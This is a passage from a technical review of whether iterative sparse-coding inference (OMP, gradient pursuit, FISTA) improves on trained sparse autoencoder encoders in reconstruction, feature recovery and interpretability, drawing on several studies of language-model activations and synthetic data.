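A trained SAE's atoms are not random, however, and checking every combination of $2k$ of them is hopeless. What one can check is the largest overlap $\mu$ between any two atoms. Any $2k$ atoms are linearly independent if $(2k-1)\mu < 1$, which guarantees uniqueness for

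$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\Big).$$

The toy dictionary has $\mu = 0.8$, so the guarantee covers only single-atom codes. The guarantee is also weak for real dictionaries. Any set of 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions includes a pair that overlaps by at least 0.019, so even an ideal dictionary of this size has a guarantee for at most 26 active atoms. If a learned dictionary has one pair of near-duplicate atoms, the guarantee again covers only single-atom codes. Such tests are very pessimistic because the most overlapping pair limits the guarantee for every code, and failing them does not mean that a particular code is ambiguous.

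Even when the exact code is unique, an algorithm may not find it. We can show this by adding a third dimension to the example and tilting the third atom into it, so that $d_3 = (0.64, 0.48, 0.6)$, while $d_1$ and $d_2$ stay in the original plane. The three atoms are now linearly independent, so $d_1 + d_2$ has only one exact code. But $d_3$ still has the largest inner product with it, 1.12 against 1 for the others. OMP picks $d_3$ first and $d_2$ second, and if $k = 2$ it stops there with a squared error of 0.47. A third step adds $d_1$, and the refit sets the coefficient of $d_3$ to exactly zero. ISTA with $\lambda = 0.2$ gets the two true coefficients nearly right, at 0.88 each, but also gives $d_3$ a coefficient of 0.03. This false coefficient shrinks in proportion to $\lambda$ and reaches zero only at $\lambda = 0$.

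## How much does reconstruction improve at a given sparsity?

At the same L0, iterative inference reconstructs real activations better than trained encoders, but the gain varies widely. On one small SAE, OMP removed more than a third of the squared error. On a set of large, carefully trained SAEs, gradient pursuit removed 3 to 5% of the unexplained variance.

### The first experiment

In an experiment for Google DeepMind, Lewis Smith took several SAEs for the neurons of a one-layer language model, each trained with a different L1 penalty. Smith ran gradient pursuit on each dictionary at a range of target L0 values and plotted loss recovered against L0, then compared each dictionary's curve with the single curve formed by the SAEs' own encoders.

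Gradient pursuit generally recovered much more of the loss than the encoders at the same L0. Smith showed this in a graph without giving exact figures, and saw similar results elsewhere in the model and in larger models.

As a control, Smith also ran gradient pursuit on a random dictionary of the same size, and the fit was very poor. The control tests whether a strong algorithm could get a decent fit from almost any large set of directions. The result shows that a good fit depends on the learned atoms, but it can't show that the language model uses them.

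Surprisingly, the dictionary from an SAE with an L0 of 99 had the best curve, even at low target L0s, where one would expect dictionaries from SAEs with a similarly low L0 to do better. With about 20 atoms per activation, it recovered more of the loss than an SAE trained to use about 20. Smith suggested that researchers should perhaps train SAEs at a higher L0 than they ultimately want and reduce it afterwards.

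To check that this was not specific to gradient pursuit, Smith used the SAEs' own encoders and set all but the $k$ largest coefficients on each input to zero. The result was similar. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* independently reports that a ReLU SAE trained with a low L1 penalty, with TopK applied after training, is sometimes better than one trained with a higher penalty to reach the same sparsity.

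At an L0 of 20, Smith's best curve uses the dictionary of the L0 = 99 SAE, while the encoder curve uses the dictionary of a much sparser SAE. The gap between the two curves therefore reflects both a better algorithm and a different dictionary. Measuring the effect of the algorithm alone requires keeping the dictionary fixed, as the later studies do.

### Is the denser dictionary really better?

Smith gave fuller results in an appendix to the gated SAE paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, comparing dictionaries at three target L0 values. Among ordinary L1 SAEs, the dictionary with a training L0 of about 99 again did best, even at targets of 10 and 30. Gated SAEs often did best near their own training L0, as one would expect. The best gated dictionary came from an SAE with an L0 of 20 to 30, and was about as good as the best ordinary one.

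This contrast fits an explanation that the appendix raises. ReLU SAEs produce many tiny coefficients, all of which count towards L0, so one with a measured L0 of 99 may rely on far fewer latents. A gated SAE has a threshold that removes tiny coefficients, so its L0 is closer to the number of latents that matter.

Another possibility is that training at a very low L0 damages the dictionary. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested this on artificial activations with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. The feature directions were all perpendicular, but some features tended to occur together and others tended not to. An SAE trained at an L0 of 11 learned every feature correctly. At an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong because it mixed its own feature with positive components of features that tended to occur with it and negative components of features that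 tended not to. An L0 of 18 also caused mixing, but many latents were still correct.

Mixing features reduces error because an SAE that can use only five atoms has to leave out about six of the eleven active features. An atom that contains a little of its feature's usual companions can partly reconstruct them without raising L0. At an L0 of 5, the mixed dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error when the training L0 is below the true one, so gradient descent will move away from it even if training starts there. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training learned the correct features, but one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 still had many wrong ones at the end.

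This supports Smith's advice to train at a higher L0 and cut back later. But it doesn't explain Smith's graph and, if anything, predicts the opposite. In the artificial data, the dictionary trained at an L0 of 5 reconstructs better at that L0 than the correct dictionary does. A better inference algorithm could not reverse this, because when atoms are perpendicular, keeping the largest projections already gives the best sparse code. In Smith's experiment, the dictionaries trained at a low L0 reconstructed worse. This difference may come from the training objective. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mainly used BatchTopK SAEs, which learn to reconstruct as well as possible with a set average number of latents. A strong L1 penalty also rewards small coefficients, so the resulting dictionary need not be the best one for any particular L0.

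The result also limits the use of ITO for comparing dictionaries, because if the target L0 is below the number of features that are truly active, the dictionary that mixes features more can get the better score. Nobody knows that number for real language models. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, sparse probing worked best at a training L0 of around 200, while many published SAEs have an L0 below 100.

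### Better choices or fewer tiny coefficients?

The encoder's tiny coefficients may inflate the measured gain from ITO as well as distort the ranking of dictionaries. Each one adds 1 to the encoder's L0 but hardly improves the reconstruction, so the encoder looks worse at a given L0 than it would without them. Gradient pursuit is less affected because it usually gives a substantial coefficient to any atom it selects. Google DeepMind's note acknowledges that this may bias the results.

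A reader raised a related objection in the comments, guessing that ITO mostly relearns the encoder and that its extra accuracy comes from uninterpretable adjustments to weakly active latents instead of from better recognition of features. To test this, the reader suggested setting all coefficients below a small threshold, perhaps 3, to zero for both methods. If the guess was right, ITO would then lose its advantage.

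Smith's team had already tried two simpler corrections to the encoder's output. One kept the encoder's top $k$ latents and re-solved for their coefficients on each input, which removes both the tiny coefficients and the shrinkage but leaves the choice of latents to the encoder. The other learned a rescaling to undo shrinkage. Gradient pursuit consistently beat both, so Smith concluded that it also chooses better latents, at least for reconstruction.

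Smith added that the threshold test would change little, because gradient pursuit rarely produces small coefficients. But the threshold would mostly affect the encoder, lowering its L0 by removing tiny coefficients, and this is the correction the encoder might need. The top-$k$ comparison is a much better answer to the objection, although Smith gave no numbers for it.

In the gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found a smaller reconstruction gap between the encoder and ITO for gated SAEs than for ordinary ones. They also froze an ordinary SAE's encoder and decoder directions, trained a rescaling and shift, and found that shrinkage alone could not explain the difference.

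### OMP with a fixed number of atoms

TopK SAEs allow a cleaner test because the encoder and the algorithm can both use exactly $k$ atoms on every input. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) ran such a test on an unusual type of SAE, with ordinary SAEs for comparison.

Each atom in an expander SAE has only a few nonzero entries, at random positions fixed before training, whereas an ordinary atom has a learned value for every dimension of the activation. The main purpose is to save storage. With seven entries per atom, a dictionary of 16,384 atoms for the 2,048-dimensional activations of Qwen2.5-3B has 114,688 learned values instead of 33.6 million. The random positions also spread any small set of atoms over many different dimensions, which helps keep sparse codes distinguishable. The encoder is tied to the decoder, so unlike an ordinary encoder it cannot learn other directions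 to compensate for overlap between atoms.

Most of the tests used Pythia-70M, a very small open model with 512-dimensional activations, and dictionaries of 4,096 atoms. Mendoza-Smith froze the expander dictionaries and compared their trained encoders with OMP, normalized iterative hard thresholding (NIHT), and CoSaMP. NIHT takes a gradient step on the whole code and then keeps only the $k$ largest coefficients. CoSaMP adds a batch of candidate atoms in each round, refits, and prunes the code back to $k$ atoms.

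OMP reduced the relative error, $\|x - \hat{x}\| / \|x\|$, by 15 to 25% at every setting. NIHT and CoSaMP reduced it by less, although they usually do better on idealized problems. Mendoza-Smith attributes this to real activations not being exact sums of $k$ atoms, a mismatch that OMP handles better because it builds up the code one atom at a time.

The table gives the relative errors from one training run with $k = 64$. The last row is for an ordinary SAE with a separate encoder.

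| Dictionary for Pythia-70M | Trained encoder | OMP | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expander, 7 entries per atom | 0.533 | 0.452 | 15% |
| Expander, 50 entries per atom | 0.485 | 0.390 | 20% |
| Expander, 200 entries per atom | 0.415 | 0.344 | 17% |
| Ordinary, 512 entries per atom | 0.343 | 0.270 | 21% |

The encoder thus accounts for about a fifth of the ordinary SAE's error. Squared error, which variance explained is based on, falls by roughly 38%. Tied encoders cannot be the main cause, since the ordinary SAE gained the most. These figures are estimates of the amortization gap. They could be too low because OMP is greedy and may miss a better code, or too high because its refit can use negative coefficients, which the trained encoders practically never do.

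#### Refitting or choosing?

Mendoza-Smith also ran a version of OMP that adds atoms in blocks, which makes it possible to see where the gain comes from. With a single block of 64, the algorithm picks all its atoms at once from their inner products with the activation, much as the encoder does, and then refits the coefficients. About 82% of its atoms are the same as the encoder's. With smaller blocks, the algorithm recomputes the residual more often, so later choices can take account of the atoms already in the code. These are the relative errors for the dictionary with seven entries per atom, from a separate run on a GPU:

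| Method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Trained encoder | 0.570 |
| 1 round of 64 atoms | 0.546 |
| 2 rounds of 32 | 0.513 |
| 4 rounds of 16 | 0.489 |
| 16 rounds of 4 | 0.465 |
| 64 rounds of 1 (ordinary OMP) | 0.458 |

Refitting accounts for about a fifth of the total gain (0.024 out of 0.112), and the rest comes from using the residual to choose atoms. This agrees with Smith's reply, on a different type of SAE and with published numbers. Four rounds give about 70% of the gain and sixteen give more than 90%.

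#### Larger models

Mendoza-Smith measured loss recovered for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 1B, again with $k = 64$. The ordinary SAEs here are much smaller than usual, with 240 and 816 atoms. This gives them as many learned decoder values as the expander SAEs with 30 and 102 entries per atom, respectively.

| Dictionary | Qwen: encoder | Qwen: OMP | Llama: encoder | Llama: OMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
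| Expander, 7 entries | 0.828 | 0.901 | 0.608 | 0.726 |
| Expander, 30 entries | 0.894 | 0.914 | 0.707 | 0.765 |
| Expander, 102 entries | 0.919 | 0.933 | 0.758 | 0.798 |
| Ordinary, 240 atoms | 0.906 | 0.909 | 0.767 | 0.772 |
| Ordinary, 816 atoms | 0.945 | 0.952 | 0.873 | 0.880 |

The gains are largest for the dictionaries with seven entries per atom. On Qwen, whose normal loss is 2.29, inserting the reconstruction from such an SAE raises the loss to about 4.6 with the encoder and about 3.6 with OMP. OMP's improvement is big, but the language model is still badly damaged.

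Inference-time optimization hardly improves reconstruction for the small ordinary SAEs, as theory would suggest. These SAEs have fewer atoms than the activation has dimensions, so their atoms can be linearly independent. If they are, a single linear map can recover all the coefficients exactly.

These results also help separate the effect of the dictionary from that of the encoder, which is what Smith first wanted ITO for. When each SAE uses its own encoder, the ordinary SAE with 240 atoms reconstructs better than the expander SAE with 30 entries on both models. With OMP on both dictionaries, its lead on Llama drops from 0.060 to 0.007, and on Qwen the expander SAE moves slightly ahead, so the encoders accounted for nearly all of the difference. For the larger pair, the ordinary SAE with 816 atoms and the expander SAE with 102 entries, most of the gap comes from the dictionaries, since OMP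 reduces it only from 0.115 to 0.082 on Llama and from 0.026 to 0.019 on Qwen.

Full-size ordinary SAEs with 16,384 atoms recovered 98% of the loss on Qwen and 96% on Llama using their own encoders, so no other algorithm could improve much on those encoders by this measure.

### A small gain on large SAEs

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried gradient pursuit on much stronger SAEs. These came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. They had several widths and an L0 of about 60, and were trained on a middle layer of the 9-billion-parameter model. On each token, gradient pursuit could use as many atoms as the encoder had used. It reduced the unexplained variance by 3 to 5%, presumably in relative terms, since the paper writes "absolute" elsewhere when it means percentage points.

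Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map that predicts an SAE's error vector $x - \hat{x}$ from the activation $x$. This splits the error into a linear part, which the map predicts, and a nonlinear remainder. For one SAE with about 16,000 latents, the two parts were roughly equal in size. In wider SAEs with the same L0, the linear part was smaller, as expected if it contains features that smaller SAEs have not learned. The nonlinear part stayed about the same, so widening SAEs alone might never remove it.

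Gradient pursuit left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, and nearly all of the improvement was in the linear part. The encoder was a plausible source of nonlinear error because whether a latent fires depends on a threshold, so choosing the wrong latents produces errors that no linear map can fully predict. If these mistakes made up most of the nonlinear error, a better algorithm should have reduced it. Engels and colleagues conclude that encoder error is only a small part of the total.

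They suggest that ITO may mainly fix easy linear errors such as shrinkage. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations, but this alone is not evidence of shrinkage. A least-squares fit satisfies $\|\hat{x}\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - \|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, so a fit whose squared error is 19% of $\|x\|^2$ is 10% shorter than $x$ even when every coefficient is optimal.

The conclusion about the encoder also depends on how good gradient pursuit is. It chooses greedily and refits only approximately, so its mistakes produce nonlinear error too. In the experiment, it did little better than the encoder on these SAEs, but a stronger algorithm might still reveal a larger encoder error.

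### Why the gains differ so much

The improvement depends partly on the type of encoder. ReLU encoders trained with an L1 penalty produce shrunken coefficients and many tiny ones, which an optimization algorithm can easily improve on. In the shrinkage test in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, re-solving changed the coefficients of ReLU SAEs more than those of TopK SAEs. JumpReLU encoders like Gemma Scope's are trained without an L1 penalty and set small values to zero, so there is less to correct.

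The amount of training may also matter. Mendoza-Smith's SAEs were trained on 200,000 different activations, compared with hundreds of millions or billions for those in the gated SAE paper. After such short training, an encoder may still perform well below the best that is possible in one pass. Some of the 21% gain on Pythia-70M could therefore disappear with longer training.

Pythia-70M also has far more active atoms relative to its number of dimensions, so they interfere with each other more. Two random directions in $n$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{n}$. If $k$ other atoms are active with coefficients of similar size, their combined interference with one atom is typically about $\sqrt{k/n}$ times a single coefficient. This is 0.35 for 64 active atoms in Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions, and 0.13 for 60 active atoms in Gemma 2 9B's 3,584 dimensions. Learned atoms are not random,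 but the estimate shows why a one-pass encoder has a much harder task on the smaller model.

Even for a single SAE, the size of the improvement can depend on the L0 chosen for the comparison. TopK encoders adapt to the $k$ they train with. Raising $k$ after training improves reconstruction slightly at first and then makes it substantially worse, according to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. A pursuit algorithm can keep reducing the error as it adds atoms, so its advantage over the encoder should be much larger well above the training L0 than at the training L0.

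The studies also use different measures and algorithms. A 21% reduction in relative error is a 38% reduction in squared error, and only the second figure is comparable with the 3 to 5% on Gemma Scope. Unlike gradient pursuit, OMP refits the coefficients exactly. The choice of measure can also change which SAE seems to benefit most. On Pythia-70M, the dictionary with seven entries per atom had the smallest percentage reduction in error, but on Qwen and Llama the same design had the largest gain in loss recovered, because its encoder had left the most loss to recover. Since the studies differ in several ways at once, we can't tell from them how much each factor contributes.

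The dictionary also limits all these gains, because an algorithm can only combine the atoms in it. In synthetic tests by O'Neill and colleagues, ITO clearly improved recovery of the true codes when it had the true dictionary, but not when the SAE also had to learn the dictionary. Getting past this limit requires changing the dictionary. For instance, Vafaii and colleagues report that using matching pursuit during training improves reconstruction on Gemma 2 2B.

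## Does better inference find the true features, or is the dictionary the limit?

Researchers can test whether inference or the dictionary is the limit by using synthetic data, for which they choose the true dictionary and codes. They can run the same inference algorithm with the true dictionary and with one that an SAE has learned, then compare the resulting codes with the true ones. Comparing reconstruction error isn't enough, because a code can have zero error and still use the wrong atoms. If the algorithm finds the true codes with the true dictionary but not with the learned one, the learned dictionary is the problem.

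Two studies do this in detail. Both score codes by MCC, here meaning the average correlation between true and inferred coefficients.

### Sixteen features in eight dimensions

O'Neill and colleagues generated activations from 16 features in eight dimensions, with three features active at a time. They first trained the encoder alone to predict the true codes, so its errors could not come from a bad dictionary or a misleading training loss. An encoder with a wide hidden layer had an MCC about 0.1 higher than the usual one-layer encoder. The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features. The one-layer design therefore loses accuracy even when it is trained on the true codes.

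Next, they fixed the true dictionary and trained the encoders to reconstruct the activations. The hidden-layer encoder again beat the ordinary one, by nearly 10%. ITO, starting from the ordinary encoder's code, did best, with an MCC of about 0.75. It may have fallen short of 1 partly because eight dimensions are too few. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, L1 methods start to recover codes reliably at about $2k\ln(m/k)$ dimensions, which would be ten here, though the formula is only rough for such a small problem.

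In the last setting, every method also had to learn the dictionary, from about 1,000 training examples. ITO lost its advantage and had about the same MCC as the SAE encoder. Classical sparse coding, which also solves for the codes during training, scored over 10% higher than either. Since ITO and sparse coding both solve for each test input's code, most of the difference between them presumably comes from their dictionaries.

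A direct comparison of the atoms supports this. The atoms from sparse coding and from the hidden-layer encoder both matched the true ones about 10% better than the SAE's did. But the hidden-layer encoder's codes were only slightly better than the SAE's, so better atoms apparently helped little without an inference method that could use them.

Sparse coding beat the SAE for nearly every combination of features and dimensions that O'Neill and colleagues tried, with the largest margins where compressed sensing predicts that recovery is possible. When some features were much more common than others, as they probably are in language models, its lead shrank and the methods' MCC fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6.

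The study probably underestimates ITO, as O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge. Their version took plain gradient steps on the L1 objective instead of using a pursuit algorithm. Their sparse coding was also basic, and a standard dictionary-learning package did considerably better. The SAE was an older design, with a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty.

### Combinations missing from training

An encoder learns patterns in its training data, including which features tend to occur together. An iterative algorithm uses only the dictionary and the current activation, so it should work better than the encoder when familiar features appear in new combinations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* tests this prediction.

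Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated noiseless activations, usually with ten active features. When feature 1 was active, the other active features always came from the first half of the feature list in the training data and from the second half in the test data. A classifier then had to predict from the code whether feature 1 had a coefficient above 0.5. A classifier that relied on the features that accompanied feature 1 in training would do well on familiar combinations and fail on the new ones.

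A more powerful encoder can close the amortization gap on its training distribution and still fail outside it. In a small example with three features in two dimensions, the training data contained features 1 and 2 together, and features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. An SAE with an extra encoder layer recovered the codes for the training pairs almost perfectly, but when features 1 and 3 appeared together, it encoded every activation as one of the training pairs.

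With the true dictionary, FISTA solved the full-size task at every scale from 50 to 10,000 features. The classifier was about 97% accurate on the new combinations. The paper gives FISTA's MCC as at least 0.95 in one place and at least 0.83 in another, but both are far above any SAE's score. The activations therefore contain enough information to recover the features.

In a harder test, Barin-Pacela and colleagues learned the dictionary too, using DL-FISTA, which is classical sparse coding with FISTA as the solver. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, its MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 training examples to 0.98 with 1,000. ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45, even with 100,000 examples, and a JumpReLU SAE got worse with more data, falling below 0.1. On new combinations, the classifier's accuracy was 0.88 with DL-FISTA's codes, 0.68 with the raw activations, and lower still with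 SAE codes.

DL-FISTA became less successful as the number of features grew, and its MCC fell to about 0.3 at 10,000 features. It still did about as well on new combinations of features as on familiar ones. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* concludes that learning large dictionaries is the main open problem.

A shortage of data could also explain much of this decline. Every run in the scaling experiment used 5,000 training examples with ten features active in each, so in the run with 5,000 features, each feature appeared only about ten times. In the 100-feature experiment, DL-FISTA's MCC was also about 0.5 when each feature appeared about ten times (100 training examples), and it needed about 100 appearances per feature to reach 0.98. The paper reports results with more data only for the 100-feature size, so it doesn't show how DL-FISTA would do on a large dictionary with enough examples.

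### Keeping the SAE's dictionary and replacing its encoder

To test ITO, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's atoms and replaced the encoder with FISTA, starting either from zero or from the SAE's own code. Neither version recovered the features much better than the original encoder did. The MCC was roughly 0.15 to 0.4 in all three cases, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for DL-FISTA with its own dictionary.

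Starting FISTA from the SAE's code helped modestly, mainly for TopK, and only when FISTA was limited to ten iterations or fewer. After 100 iterations, FISTA had reached the same solution with or without this starting point, as expected for a convex problem.

These runs all used the same L1 penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$, and tuning it improved ITO's results somewhat. With 5,000 features, FISTA with the best penalty reached an MCC of about 0.4 on ReLU and JumpReLU SAE dictionaries, compared with about 0.25 for the SAEs' own encoders. With the true dictionary, FISTA reached about 0.95. Better inference thus closed about a fifth of the gap, and the learned dictionary accounted for the rest.

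In its conference abstract, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* attributes the SAEs' failures to amortization and states that per-input inference "substantially improves" performance on new combinations, even with an SAE's dictionary. The preprint instead calls the dictionary the bottleneck, although one of its appendices also reports consistent gains from replacing the encoder. The detailed results partly support both accounts, since replacing the encoder often helps but, with most of these dictionaries, doesn't come close to recovering the true codes.

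TopK SAEs were an exception, at least on small problems. With 100 features, the TopK SAE's atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones. Using this dictionary, FISTA reached an MCC of 0.87 on new combinations, before any further training of the atoms. In the experiment on training data, at the same size, the TopK encoder's MCC never exceeded about 0.45, even on familiar combinations. The two figures come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that ITO can help a great deal when the atoms are nearly right.

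The TopK dictionary was also a good starting point for DL-FISTA. Five rounds of updates raised the MCC from 0.87 to 0.94, while a random dictionary needed about 50 rounds to reach 0.94.

It is unclear whether TopK keeps this advantage in larger dictionaries. According to the preprint's text, the advantage vanishes by 5,000 features, but according to a figure caption, the similarity stays above 0.9 at every size. If the caption is right, something other than the dictionary limits TopK at larger sizes.

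### Why the atoms are wrong

The atoms' errors were in their directions, not their lengths. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave the SAE atoms the true lengths, nothing changed. At 5,000 features, the atoms learned by the SAEs and by DL-FISTA had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.2 to 0.35 with the true atoms.

When atoms are this far from the true features, how an algorithm sets their coefficients hardly matters. On inputs with ten active features out of 5,000, the ReLU SAE activated about 120 latents, of which about one was correct. The TopK SAE activated ten, and one of them was correct on about a third of inputs. Keeping the same latents but re-solving for their coefficients by least squares lowered the MCC further.

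Some of these SAEs were weak baselines, though. On smaller problems, the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated about 90% of their latents, so their codes were not sparse. Their precision was about 0.1, which is what activating every latent would give when ten of 100 features are active. A stronger sparsity penalty might have produced better dictionaries.

A different set of SAEs showed the same mismatch between reconstruction quality and atom recovery on the more realistic SynthSAEBench data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a BatchTopK SAE with 100 active latents explained 89% of the variance, but the best matches between true and learned atoms had an average cosine similarity of only 0.49. A TopK SAE with the same number of active latents explained 95% and had a similarity of 0.83. Matryoshka SAEs had the lowest similarity, 0.38, but had done best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's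 own tests on the benchmark, so training details may matter as much as the design.

One-pass encoders may themselves be part of the reason for bad atoms. Vafaii and colleagues point out that inference and dictionary learning depend on each other during training, because the training signal for the atoms passes through the inferred code. For the squared error, a gradient step changes atom $i$ by

$$d_i \leftarrow d_i + \eta\, z_i\, r,$$

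where $r$ is the residual and $\eta$ absorbs constant factors. An atom therefore changes only on inputs where its latent is active, and it moves towards whatever the code has left unexplained. If the encoder turns on the wrong latents, both the set of atoms that change and the direction of the change are wrong.

This can damage even a perfect dictionary. In the earlier three-atom example, a TopK encoder with $k = 2$ represents the activation $d_3 = (0.8, 0.6)$ as $d_3 + 0.8\,d_1$. The false $0.8\,d_1$ term leaves a residual of $(-0.8, 0)$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the update moves $d_3$ to $(0.72, 0.6)$, and rescaling it to length one leaves it about three degrees from the true direction. The correct code would have left no residual, so the atom would not have moved.

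Training also adjusts the encoder, which can reduce these errors but cannot eliminate them when atoms overlap. Amortization and bad dictionaries are therefore not entirely separate explanations, because the encoder's mistakes during training can produce the bad atoms. ITO cannot prevent this because it runs only after training. This would also explain why sparse coding improved on the encoder in O'Neill and colleagues' last experiment but ITO did not. But training with a one-pass encoder does not always produce a bad dictionary, as the TopK SAE with 100 features shows.

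### Small gains on language models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also trained DL-FISTA dictionaries on real activations, with 2,048 atoms for Pythia-70M and 16,384 for Gemma 2 2B. To compare the methods on eight text-classification tasks, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones, they trained a classifier on each method's codes and another on the raw activations. The table shows mean test accuracy in percent.

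| Input to the classifier | Gemma 2 2B | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| DL-FISTA codes | 95.79 | 92.38 |
| SAE codes | 94.63 | 92.21 |
| Raw activations | 95.62 | 92.21 |

On Gemma, DL-FISTA beat the TopK SAE on all eight tasks, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points. The average lead was 1.2 points, which means about a fifth fewer errors. DL-FISTA beat the raw activations on six tasks and lost on two, with an average lead of only 0.17 points.

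Its lead over both the SAE and the raw activations on Pythia was also 0.17 points. With 1,000 test examples per task, this is about 14 more correct answers out of 8,000. The raw-activation classifier's accuracy varied by about as much between training runs. Both Pythia dictionaries were also trained on only 50,000 tokens, so neither shows how well its method could work with a normal amount of data.

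The results show that DL-FISTA can run on a dictionary of realistic size without losing information that a classifier needs. They are much weaker evidence about whether it finds the model's features. The classifier can combine many latents, so it can do well even if no single latent matches the concept. A classifier that uses the raw activations instead does almost as well.

The experiment doesn't separate inference from the dictionary either, because DL-FISTA changes both. A fairer test of ITO would also run FISTA on the TopK SAE's atoms. The tasks also include no deliberately held-out combinations of concepts, the setting where iterative inference had its clearest advantage in the synthetic experiments.

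### Pruning the encoder's code

A much simpler correction may be enough when the dictionary is fairly good. In March 2026, one user's Claude agents searched for ways to improve SAEs on SynthSAEBench and found a solution with an F1 of 0.989. The best SAE in the benchmark's original tests had scored 0.88, and logistic-regression classifiers trained on the true labels had scored 0.97.

The solution's main new idea is a leave-one-out rule, which checks each active latent to see whether the reconstruction needs it. The encoder first computes a code as usual. If $r$ is the residual and the atoms have length one, the rule gives latent $i$ the score

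$$s_i = z_i + d_i^\top r.$$

A latent's score is the coefficient that would fit best if all the other coefficients stayed the same. The rule sets a latent to zero if its score is at or below a threshold, and leaves the remaining coefficients unchanged. It computes all the scores in one pass and removes about a third of the active latents.

The score is closely related to the effect of removing the latent, which changes the squared error by

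$$\|r + z_i d_i\|^2 - \|r\|^2 = z_i\,(2s_i - z_i).$$

Removing a latent therefore reduces the error whenever $s_i$ is less than half of $z_i$. With a threshold of zero, the rule drops only latents that clearly make the reconstruction worse. A higher threshold may also drop some that help a little.

The rule corrects the TopK error in the three-atom example. The code $d_3 + 0.8\,d_1$ leaves a residual of $(-0.8, 0)$, so the score is $0.8 - 0.8 = 0$ for latent 1 and $1 - 0.64 = 0.36$ for latent 3. With a threshold of zero, the rule removes latent 1 and leaves the correct code. This is a crude form of explaining away, because latent 1's score now depends on what latent 3 accounts for.

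Scoring all the latents at once can also make the rule remove too many. For the same activation, the ReLU encoder with no bias gives the code $(0.8, 0.6, 1)$. Without latent 3, the other two would reconstruct the activation perfectly, so latent 3 scores zero. Latents 1 and 2 also score zero, so the rule removes all three. Removing one latent at a time and recomputing the residual would avoid this but would take more steps.

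The F1 of 0.989 is for the whole solution, so the rule's own contribution is unknown. The agents also optimized directly for this one benchmark, so part of the gain is likely specific to its data. Nobody has shown that the rule works on language models.

Even so, the result is a counterexample to the idea that post-training inference can't do much for an SAE. ITO doesn't change the atoms, and the result fits with *Stop Probing, Start Coding* if the value of better inference depends on how accurate the atoms already are. When an atom points roughly at its feature, an algorithm can use the other atoms to work out whether the feature is present, but when the atoms have a similarity of 0.25 with the true features, there is no correct set of latents to find.

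An SAE's latents can also fire on almost exactly the right inputs while their directions are noticeably off. Another AI-driven search on SynthSAEBench, which used a LISTA-style encoder among other changes, reached an F1 of 0.97, but the MCC between its atoms and the true ones was only 0.84. Perfect inference would not have fixed this, since training 4,096 atoms on the benchmark's true codes gives an MCC of only about 0.87. The atoms presumably shift to make up for the features that have no latent.

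## Are the new codes more or less interpretable?

ITO leaves every atom unchanged, so it doesn't affect uses that need only the atoms, such as steering. But it changes when each latent fires and how strongly. The new codes are more interpretable if those firings are easier to describe, or if they correspond better to what the language model is doing.

Researchers can check whether a latent's firings are easy to describe by reading the text on which it fires. They can also have a language model write a description, then test how well that description predicts the latent's activations on new text. Sparse probing tests whether a few latents can predict a concept chosen in advance. These methods show whether a code makes sense to people, but a latent can match a human concept without being used in the language model's computation.

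Interventions test interpretability more directly. Removing latent $i$ from an activation means subtracting $z_i d_i$, so the result depends on the coefficient $z_i$ and therefore on the inference method. SAEBench (Karvonen et al.) includes a test called RAVEL, which measures whether such changes are selective. For instance, changing the latents for a city's country should alter the model's answer about the country but not about the local language. RAVEL scores tend to rise with L0, so a fair comparison between an encoder and ITO needs the same L0 here too.

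### Strong activations agree, weak ones don't

In Google DeepMind's April 2024 note, Smith took an SAE with an L0 of about 40, ran gradient pursuit with the same target L0, and plotted one latent's activation under ITO against its activation under the encoder. Smith chose the latent arbitrarily, apart from checking that it was interpretable. The two values were highly correlated when the latent fired strongly but barely correlated when it fired weakly. The two methods also typically activated different latents on the same input, especially among those that fire weakly.

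Smith didn't know whether weak activations are mostly noise, in which case the disagreement matters little, or whether the two methods detect weak but real features differently. Correlation would drop somewhat in either case. If two methods measure the same quantity with errors of a fixed size, their results correlate well over a wide range but poorly within a narrow band near zero, where the errors are as large as the real differences. The plot therefore can't show which method is better on weak activations.

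Smith also inspected a few latents by hand and found no obvious difference in interpretability. This is very weak evidence. If ITO made 45% of latents clearly harder to interpret, a researcher who inspected five at random would still have a 5% chance ($0.55^5$) of seeing none of them. If it affected only a tenth of latents, the researcher would miss them all more often than not. Inspections also tend to focus on a latent's strongest examples, where the two methods agree. Smith did not recommend using ITO in place of an SAE's encoder until the interpretability of ITO's codes had been studied more closely.

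### Old descriptions, new activations

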